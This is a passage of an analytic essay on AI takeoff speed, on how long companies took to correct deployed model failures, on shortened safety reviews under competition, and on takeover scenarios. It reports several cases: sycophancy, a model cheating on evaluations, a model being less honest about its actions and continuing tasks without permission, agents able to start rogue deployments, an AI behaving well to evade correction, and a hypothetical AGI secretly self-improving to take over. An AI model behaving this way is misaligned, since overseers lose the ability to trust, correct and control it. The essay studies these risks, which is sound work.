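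The research organisation Forethought has made the most detailed estimates. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that the loop compresses more than three years of progress into less than one at about 60%, and more than ten years into one at about 20%. Because their range for r includes values well below 1, progress could also slow down instead of accelerating.

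### Computing power as a bottleneck

The strongest reason to expect less acceleration is that AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. A thousand researchers sharing one small computer would spend most of their time waiting for it. Let a be the share of research effort that depends on labour, with the rest depending on computing power. If the supply of chips is fixed, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. With r at 1.5, each doubling would be 21% shorter than the last if only labour mattered (a = 1), but 12% longer if labour and computing power mattered equally (a = 0.5). The same rate of discovery can therefore give a loop that speeds up or one that slows down.

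Better AI could make up for some of the shortage of computing power. It could choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and catch bugs before they waste a week of computing. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. But some ideas work well in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them on nearly full-sized models, which keep growing.

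Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek covering 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily these companies could replace computing power with research labour. In the basic model, the two are good substitutes, which would allow AI to keep speeding up its own development. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, they are complements, so extra labour achieves little without extra chips. Four companies over ten years do not provide enough data to choose between the models, and AI did not do much of the research in any of those years.

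The newest evidence suggests a weaker bottleneck, at least for now. Lorica reports that METR found nothing obvious at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders must take this finding largely on trust. In its September report, OpenAI says it expects computing power to become more important as other obstacles disappear.

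### How far this is from a fast takeoff

A rough calculation shows the distance. If a takeoff consists of ten doublings, it would last three years at the present doubling time of 3.6 months. That is a slow takeoff, and one in which developers could make many two-month corrections. To fit ten doublings into three weeks, AI would have to double in capability about every two days. The doubling time would have to become 52 times shorter, which means halving it nearly six times. It has halved about once since METR first estimated it at seven months. (The choice of ten doublings is arbitrary, and time horizons are an imperfect stand-in for general capability.)

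How long six halvings would take depends on whether the acceleration compounds, and the one doubling of pace observed so far is consistent with either possibility. Suppose the last halving took a year, roughly as METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies. If each of the next six also takes a year, a fast takeoff is six years away. If each takes half as long as the one before, all six will be over within a year. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which assumes compounding, also reaches superintelligence within a year.

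Both extrapolations are probably too simple. The faster one holds only if r is well above 1 and computing power doesn't limit progress, and Forethought's central estimate implies a much gentler acceleration. The slower one doesn't account for the possibility that AI takes over the parts of research that people still do. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If those dates are right, evidence that would distinguish a gentle acceleration from a runaway one may start to appear within a year or so.

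Yudkowsky's critical try could still come without a takeoff of this kind, since he expects the decisive gain in capability to follow a period of ordinary-looking progress. So far, though, the measurements better fit Christiano's picture of that period, in which AI improves itself slowly, with a lot of human help, before it can do so quickly. People inside the companies, where the most capable models run for weeks or months before release, are best placed to notice a change. Anthropic has already withheld from the public most of the evidence that persuaded METR that the pace had doubled.

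## How long corrections have taken

The earlier calculations assume that a correction takes two months. In developers' own accounts of failures in 2025 and 2026, corrections took from 16 hours to more than five months. The time depended mostly on whether the developer was stopping a failure or repairing its cause. Companies have usually been able to stop a failure within hours or days by pausing the model, going back to an earlier version or adding an instruction. Finding out why the model failed, and changing its software or training, has often taken weeks or months.

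### Withdrawing a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users noticeably more than the old one. It also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers were trying not to cause new problems. The restoration finished about four days after the rollout had.

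The first sign had come before the release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the checks before release measured it. The automatic tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI went with those results over the testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The company acted quickly once it believed there was a problem, but it could have avoided the episode if it had believed its testers.

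Fixing the cause took longer than restoring the old version. When OpenAI published its account on 2 May, a week after the full release, it was still working out what had happened. Its early view was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

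Going back to the old version removed the flattery but did not solve the problem of how to use thumbs-up ratings safely in the next one. OpenAI said in its first notice about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would refine its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. These plans show when OpenAI began the lasting repair but not when it finished.

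### Finding faults in the software around Claude

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models made some of the models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the first bug began on 5 August, when the system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic divided work among its servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began, and finished rolling out the fix by 18 September.

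The second bug put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. It began on 25 August, and eight days later Anthropic reversed the change that had caused it.

The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programmers' code into instructions for a chip. When Claude chose its next word, the bug sometimes removed the most likely word from consideration. Anthropic noticed words going missing in December 2024 and added a workaround. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but it had been hiding a deeper bug for eight months. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic eventually replaced the faulty approximation with an exact calculation that was slightly less efficient. It was still working with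 the compiler's developers on a repair when it published its account.

Anthropic was slow to detect the three bugs because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which kept its test scores high. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different machines, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, points out that the company's privacy rules limit which conversations its engineers can read, so they could not examine many of the faulty answers. InfoQ quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

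Anthropic also announced success a little early. On 9 September it reported in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, that it had resolved two bugs. Three days later it added that one of them had also affected an older model, Claude Opus 3. It closed the incident on 17 September. Correction times varied a great deal even within this one company. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) contrasts the bug that affected Sonnet 4 for almost a month with problems that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

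Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports six weeks of complaints, while Anthropic said its investigation lasted a month. The last fix came 47 days after the first harmful change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, and a different step delayed the correction of each.

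On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, because the program sometimes reasoned for so long that it appeared frozen. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make it clearer that people could change the setting, but most kept the new default, and the company restored the old one on 7 April. Anthropic had made the change deliberately, so it didn't need to search for the cause, but it took most of the 34 days to decide that the change had been a mistake.

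The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the program keep clearing it at every later step, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had taken earlier actions. The bug had passed human and AI reviews and several types of automated test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the change.

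The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The fault lasted only four days, partly because engineers were already investigating the other complaints. The case also shows that an instruction can take longer to test than to write, which matters if people hope to correct an AI by adding instructions in a hurry.

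Anthropic later checked whether AI could have found the forgetting bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This modestly supports Carlsmith's hope that AI can speed up correction as well as progress. But Anthropic already knew which code contained the bug, and finding that code had been much of the work.

### Correcting Grok by changing its instructions

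Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update accidentally restored some instructions that xAI had retired. Grok began to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. It made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

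According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying model. If that is right, deleting the instructions removed the immediate cause, and no retraining was necessary. Noticing the posts and deciding to act took longer than any other step before the chatbot stopped, even though anyone on X could read the posts. Musk gave a somewhat different explanation on 9 July, saying Grok had been too ready to comply with users. New instructions can restrain such a tendency, but it may remain in the model.

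xAI had already made two quick corrections that year. In February, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said the company reversed this immediately once people pointed it out, as Fortune (2025) reported. Users could find the instruction because xAI let them read the system prompt. In May, Grok made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in answers on a variety of topics. It appeared normal the next day, and xAI said an employee had got round its review process.

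A week after the July incident, xAI changed the instructions again. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) explains that, when asked for its opinion, the model had inferred that it should agree with Musk or xAI and looked up what Musk thought.

In the February, May and July 7 cases, a harmful change reached the public without an adequate check. xAI could remove each change within about a day of noticing it, but more than four months after the first, its process still allowed another. How long correction took therefore depends on whether it means removing a bad instruction or fixing the process that released it.

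### A fault that reached the next model

The clearest example of the gap between stopping a behavior and repairing it is the overuse of "goblin" and "gremlin" by OpenAI's models. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it addressed them in an oddly familiar way. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its answers and asked colleagues to check for those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen 175% and "gremlin" 52%. The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause at the time.

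The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. In training, the reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's writing as training material.

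OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it had the habit too. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins. When the company published its account on 29 April, more than five months after it first saw the pattern, its new model still relied on that instruction. The account included a command that users could run to remove it.

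Goblins are harmless, so OpenAI had little reason to hurry, and it would presumably have given a dangerous habit more attention in November. But a harmful habit could spread the same way. If a reward had taught GPT-5.1 to hide failed tests, and OpenAI had not found that reward before it started training GPT-5.5, the new model might have learned to hide them too. An instruction to stop would then have had to work against the model's training.

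It is better to find a fault before release. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that in September OpenAI cancelled a model due in October. The model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to continue a task without asking permission. Those are serious faults in an AI that is supposed to check with people before acting. The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

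OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety document for the next version, on 17 November, 50 days after the news of the cancellation. Those 50 days are a poor measure of how long the repair took, because OpenAI had found the faults before the news came out and may already have been working on GPT-6.2. The release of a new model is also not by itself proof that the old faults are gone.

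### Where the time went

The table compares five of the failures. "Recognition" means the company knew it had a fault to correct, even if it had not yet found the cause.

| Failure | Release | First sign | Recognition | Stopgap | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | Testers' unease before release | 27 April | New instructions on 27 April, rollback on 28–29 April | Changes to training, still only plans in early May |
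| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Users' complaints in August | Early September | None before the fix | 4 September, everywhere by 18 September |
| Forgetting in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | Users' complaints, exact date unclear | By 10 April | None before the fix | 10 April |
| Extremist posts by Grok | 7 July 2025 | Public posts within 16 hours | 8 July | Pause on 8 July | Removal of the old instructions after the pause |
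| Goblins in OpenAI's models | November 2025 | November 2025 | Around March 2026 | Instruction in Codex by late April | Changed training, too late for GPT-5.5 |

Detection was the slowest step for the misrouted Claude requests, and diagnosis took much of the time for the forgetting bug. For the GPT-4o and goblin problems, which both came from training, the lasting repair took longest. Giving the model an instruction does not appear to have been the slow step in any of these cases. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions the same day it recognised the problem.

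An instruction-following AI makes corrections easy to deliver, but delivery was already quick, which limits how much time such an AI would save. It would help more if people could ask it what was wrong and get a reliable answer, as Herd proposes, because that could shorten detection and diagnosis. In these cases, most of the useful information came from users. Anthropic says the specific, reproducible examples people sent in made it possible to identify and fix the Claude Code problems.

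### Failures missing from the record

These times probably understate how long corrections take, because the table can include only faults that somebody has found. Suppose ten faults begin in January, and five take a month to find while the other five take two years. Someone who lists the known faults in December will see only the first five and conclude that detection takes a month, when the true average is 12.5 months. Companies also choose which failures to describe in public, and may prefer those they have fixed.

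The failures were also largely reversible. OpenAI and Anthropic could go back to earlier software, and xAI could switch off Grok's replies. Some harm may still have lasted. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the flattering version came out, according to OpenAI, and some may have acted on its encouragement before the weekend was over. Restoring the old version would leave much more harm in place if the AI were an agent that moves money or copies software to other companies' machines.

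None of these systems appears to have resisted correction. GPT-4o kept flattering people while OpenAI watched it, so the fault was easy to confirm. An AI that wanted to keep its habits could have behaved well that weekend and waited for its developers to lose interest. The cases also provide little evidence about failures that testing cannot reveal, since users could see all of these faults once the models were in use.

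These times might overstate how long an urgent correction would take, because most of the faults were annoying rather than dangerous, so the companies kept their services running while they investigated. If lives had been at risk, Anthropic could have shut Claude down on 29 August and let its engineers read more conversations. That would have stopped the failure much sooner, but it would have helped less with diagnosing the compiler bug, which was difficult because the bug behaved so inconsistently.

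### How far AI advances during a correction

The length of each correction, L, runs from the day the fault reached the public, because signs of it could have appeared from then on. In that time, capability at the frontier grows by a factor of 2^(L/D), where D is the doubling time. The table compares the present doubling time of 3.6 months with about 27 days, which it would reach after halving twice more.

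| Length of correction | Example | Growth if D is 3.6 months | Growth if D is 27 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | Withdrawing the GPT-4o update after its full release | 3% | 11% |
| 14 days | Roughly, fixing the forgetting bug in Claude Code | 9% | 43% |
| 30 days | First correcting the routing of Claude requests | 21% | 2.1-fold |
| 60 days | A hypothetical two-month repair | 46% | 4.6-fold |
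| 6 months | Roughly, the goblin habit up to OpenAI's account | 3.2-fold | 100-fold |

Faster progress matters much more for long corrections than for short ones. If progress became four times as fast, the frontier would be only 11% more capable by the time a company had spent four days withdrawing a model. If the company needed six months to repair the cause, the frontier would be 100 times more capable by the end, compared with about three times at the current pace. Rolling back to an earlier version, if a safe one exists, therefore remains useful at a pace that would make slow repairs almost hopeless.

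The formula can also be used to find how much time a correction can take. If a company wants to finish before capability has grown by 10%, it has about 15 days at the present pace and a little under four at the faster pace. Fifteen days is just enough for a fault like the forgetting bug. The 30 days that Anthropic needed for the routing bug would be too long at either pace.

The table assumes that corrections would take as long as they do now even if progress were faster. AI tools might shorten them, as the test with Opus 4.7 suggests, but more complicated systems might be harder to diagnose. The doubling time also may not stay constant, and the ability to evade an instruction may not grow at the same rate as time horizons.

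The table also doesn't measure harm. At the present pace, frontier capability would have grown by less than half a per cent in the 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok. Grok's posts still did harm in that time, because it could already write them.

A smooth growth rate can also hide an important deadline. When a fault passes from one model to the next, the time available for a full repair depends on when the developer chooses to begin the next training run. In the goblin case, whether GPT-5.5 had started training mattered more than how much capability had grown by March. Before training started, OpenAI could have removed the faulty reward from the new model's training. Once training was under way, the company used an instruction to limit the habit.

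## Competition and shortened safety reviews

Developers decide when to train and release their next model, and they know they may fall behind competitors if they wait for a correction. The pace of progress limits how long a correction can take, but competition affects how much of that time developers use. In 2025 and 2026, outside evaluators usually had between three working days and three weeks with a new model before its release, and leading companies released new models about every ten weeks.

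### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

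A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

For example, if complete precautions take three months and the teams' head starts range from zero to six months, µ is 2.

Suppose five teams compete with µ at 2 and e at 1, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all five take complete precautions, each has a 20% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. The cost is an extra 1% risk of disaster in the 20% of cases in which it would have won anyway, or a fifth of a point. Cutting therefore pays, and the other teams reason in the same way. As they all cut, winning becomes less valuable,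 because the winner's AI is more likely to cause a disaster. They stop when the gain equals the cost, at

s = µ/(en),

which here is 40%. The chance of disaster is then 60%, although every team would prefer a race in which all of them had been careful. With only two teams, each has a 50% chance of winning, so a cut of one point costs as much as it gains, and both take complete precautions.

The table gives the chance of disaster when teams know more, with µ still at 2 and e at 1.

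| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when caution would make them lose. If every team has full information, the most capable team always wins, but its level of safety is only its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If the leader were more careful, the runner-up would be tempted to cut its own precautions and overtake. In the example with months, a team one month ahead takes a third of the precautions, and a team three months ahead takes all of them.

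Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. With enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk for five uninformed teams falls from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging teams. Having fewer teams usually lowers the risk too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

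These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single finish line and no laws or customers, whereas real companies release many AI models and can lose business over an unsafe one. But it shows why slower progress might not make developers more careful. If everyone's progress slows while leads and precautions still take the same number of months, µ and the level of safety each team chooses do not change.

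### How long evaluators have had

*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers of its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority, and pointed to its automated tools and tests of nearly final versions.

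Automation could reasonably explain part of the cut in review time, since a program can run in an hour what once took people a week. It helps less with dangers that nobody has written a test for yet. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports that some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities were found only after two months of testing.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person spot-checked it. The table shows the main cases from 2025 and 2026. (SecureBio is an organisation that tests models for biological risks.)

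| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
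| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing times are short, but they have not fallen steadily. METR had three times as long to test GPT-5 as GPT-4.5, and it had only six days to test o1-preview in September 2024. Many developers do not disclose testing times, so these cases may not be typical.

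The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. GPT-5 came closest to this, as METR received an early version four weeks before the release and shared preliminary results three weeks later.

Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo said it would need a significant amount of time to develop the experiments it wanted, and it gave no formal assessment.

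In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, debug them and run them again. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous capability or report one that isn't there. Longer reviews take up the developer's staff time and can disrupt its release schedule. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce this burden by using standard procedures and appointing one person to deal with evaluators.

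More time for safety review would not solve every problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because such behaviour suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It says an ordinary test before release cannot settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

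OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on its private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### A new model every ten weeks

Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's recent models have come out at about the same interval. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, Fortune (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as newly released on 8 September, and OpenAI published its safety document for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

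A review of 20 business days would take up about 40% of a ten-week interval between releases. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the frontier advances by about 19% in those four weeks, which is roughly how far a company might fall behind if it waited while its rivals carried on. The loss could be smaller, because engineers can work on the next model while evaluators test the current one. But then the next model may already be in training when the evaluators find a fault, as GPT-5.5 was when OpenAI traced the goblin habit. With releases every ten weeks, at least two would come out before a six-month repair was finished.

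A review before public release can also come too late, because companies use their best models internally first. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which AI runs without the company's permission. The agents could not have made these deployments very hard to stop, but METR expected doing so to become substantially easier for them within months. METR recommends regular outside reviews of how companies use AI internally.

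Anthropic's policy of February 2026 covers some of this internal use. If the company determines that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of them. This requirement applies to any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Such a model could therefore work on its successor for a month before anyone outside the company read about its risks.

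Outside review of a company's whole safety argument can come even later. The public had already been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the model.

Companies sometimes accept a delay or a long inspection. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over faults in its behaviour, and Anthropic let METR examine its research for eleven weeks. Both decisions were voluntary, so neither shows what a company would do if a close rival were about to overtake it.

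### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several developers' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote allowed exceptions, at first only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the next version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would also make the case for regulation to the US government.

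Other companies adopted similar conditions in 2025, according to the essay *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*. In February, Google DeepMind made any pause of its own depend on the rest of the industry adopting the same measures. In April, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival released high-risk AI without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the same revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

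Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but some stronger ones, including security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are now only recommendations. In return, it promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models.

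Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal. Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix to Anthropic's policy describes when the company would delay development. It covers models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors when it revised the policy in July.

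The promise to wait when in the lead closely resembles how the leading team behaves in the race model, where it takes full precautions only when it knows it is far enough ahead. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. Under the February wording, whether it would then have to delay depends partly on how close it believes OpenAI and Google are.

### The case for keeping up

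Anthropic argues in its defence that the risk to the world depends on every developer. If one company stopped to improve its safeguards and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

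The strength of this defence depends on how much a delay would help the rival. Suppose a company's AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if the company hurries and 5% if it waits, while its rival's AI has a 30% chance. If the company would certainly win by hurrying but has a 50% chance of losing if it waits, waiting gives an overall risk of 17.5%, slightly below the 20% from hurrying. If waiting makes it certain to lose, the risk is 30%. With these made-up numbers, hurrying is safer only if waiting gives the rival more than a 60% chance of winning. A company that likes being first has a reason to overestimate both that chance and its rivals' carelessness. Every company can also make this argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none of them waits.

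The calculation also leaves out how stopping might affect other people. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They worry that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own, and argue that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation. Even so, they came to view the change more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old policy gave it a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would have been expensive. They would rather the company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break.

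The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* is more critical, describing the change as part of a trend in which companies weaken their commitments as profits become more tempting. It says that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all lack robust commitments not to release AI that they consider highly dangerous. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but a rival deciding whether to wait too cannot rely on Anthropic to do so.

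### Obedient AI in many hands

The race discussed so far is to build a powerful AI first. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd describes a contest that could begin after several groups have succeeded, even if every AI obeys its principal perfectly. He argues that the first AGIs will probably follow orders, partly because the people in charge of them like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's.

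The first group with an AGI could prevent such a contest by stopping anyone else from building one, which Herd calls a pivotal act. He thinks that in a slow takeoff, the first AGI would not be powerful enough to do this cleanly. It would have to sabotage other projects by hacking them and then watch for new ones, and the attempt might fail or even start a nuclear war. Its principals might also be too afraid to try. More and more groups would then acquire AGIs able to improve themselves.

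Eventually, someone might order an AGI to hide, improve itself as fast as possible and take over. It could secretly build robot factories and use them to expand its computing power and develop weapons. Herd expects that whoever gives this order first will probably win. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but each has a reason to attack before somebody else does. He particularly fears that selfish or vicious people would attack first, because decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

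The chance that some group orders its AI to improve itself depends heavily on the number of groups. If each has an independent 1% chance per year of giving the order, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 39% with five groups and 99% with fifty. Relying on principals to order their AIs not to self-improve offers no protection in this case, because the principal wants the AI to improve.

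A commenter argued that if the first attack wins, the attacker must be able to stop everyone else from building AGI, which seems to contradict the claim that a pivotal act is so difficult. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be dangerous and bloody, so that well-meaning people put it off until someone worse acts. After the discussion, though, he changed his forecast to say that the first groups would probably see the danger and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before AGIs able to improve themselves had spread. Another commenter doubted this because a pivotal act would be illegal and no AI company seemed to be planning one. This commenter thought governments were more likely to try, but noted that the United States did not stop the Soviet Union from building a nuclear bomb.

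Herd acknowledges that nuclear weapons also provide some grounds for hope. The countries that have them have so far avoided a nuclear war, though there are only nine. He thinks a handful of governments with powerful AIs could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless they found new ways to cooperate. One commenter suggested they could agree in advance to share the enormous wealth AI would create, so that each would have less to gain from attacking. Herd liked the idea for a small group, but thought it would not restrain everyone if AGI spread to "teenagers and other malcontents".

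Others proposed controlling the supply of advanced chips, or designing chips that stop working without regular authorisation under a treaty. Herd expected countries to cheat, and thought enough chips probably already existed to build AGI once algorithms improved. Another commenter found a peaceful loss of control more plausible than a war between people, because humans would gradually hand their decisions to AIs.

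Herd's argument assumes that attack is much easier than defence and that an attacker can prepare cheaply or secretly. If AI research continues to need enormous data centres, a small group in hiding might never catch up with companies and governments running similar AIs on far more chips. A single new weapon that nobody could defend against would remove the advantage of having more chips. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd still thought that AGI would probably favour aggressive first movers. The only realistic way he saw to limit its spread was for governments to take control of it early, perhaps with an agreement between the United States and China.

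### Why a slow takeoff can leave little time

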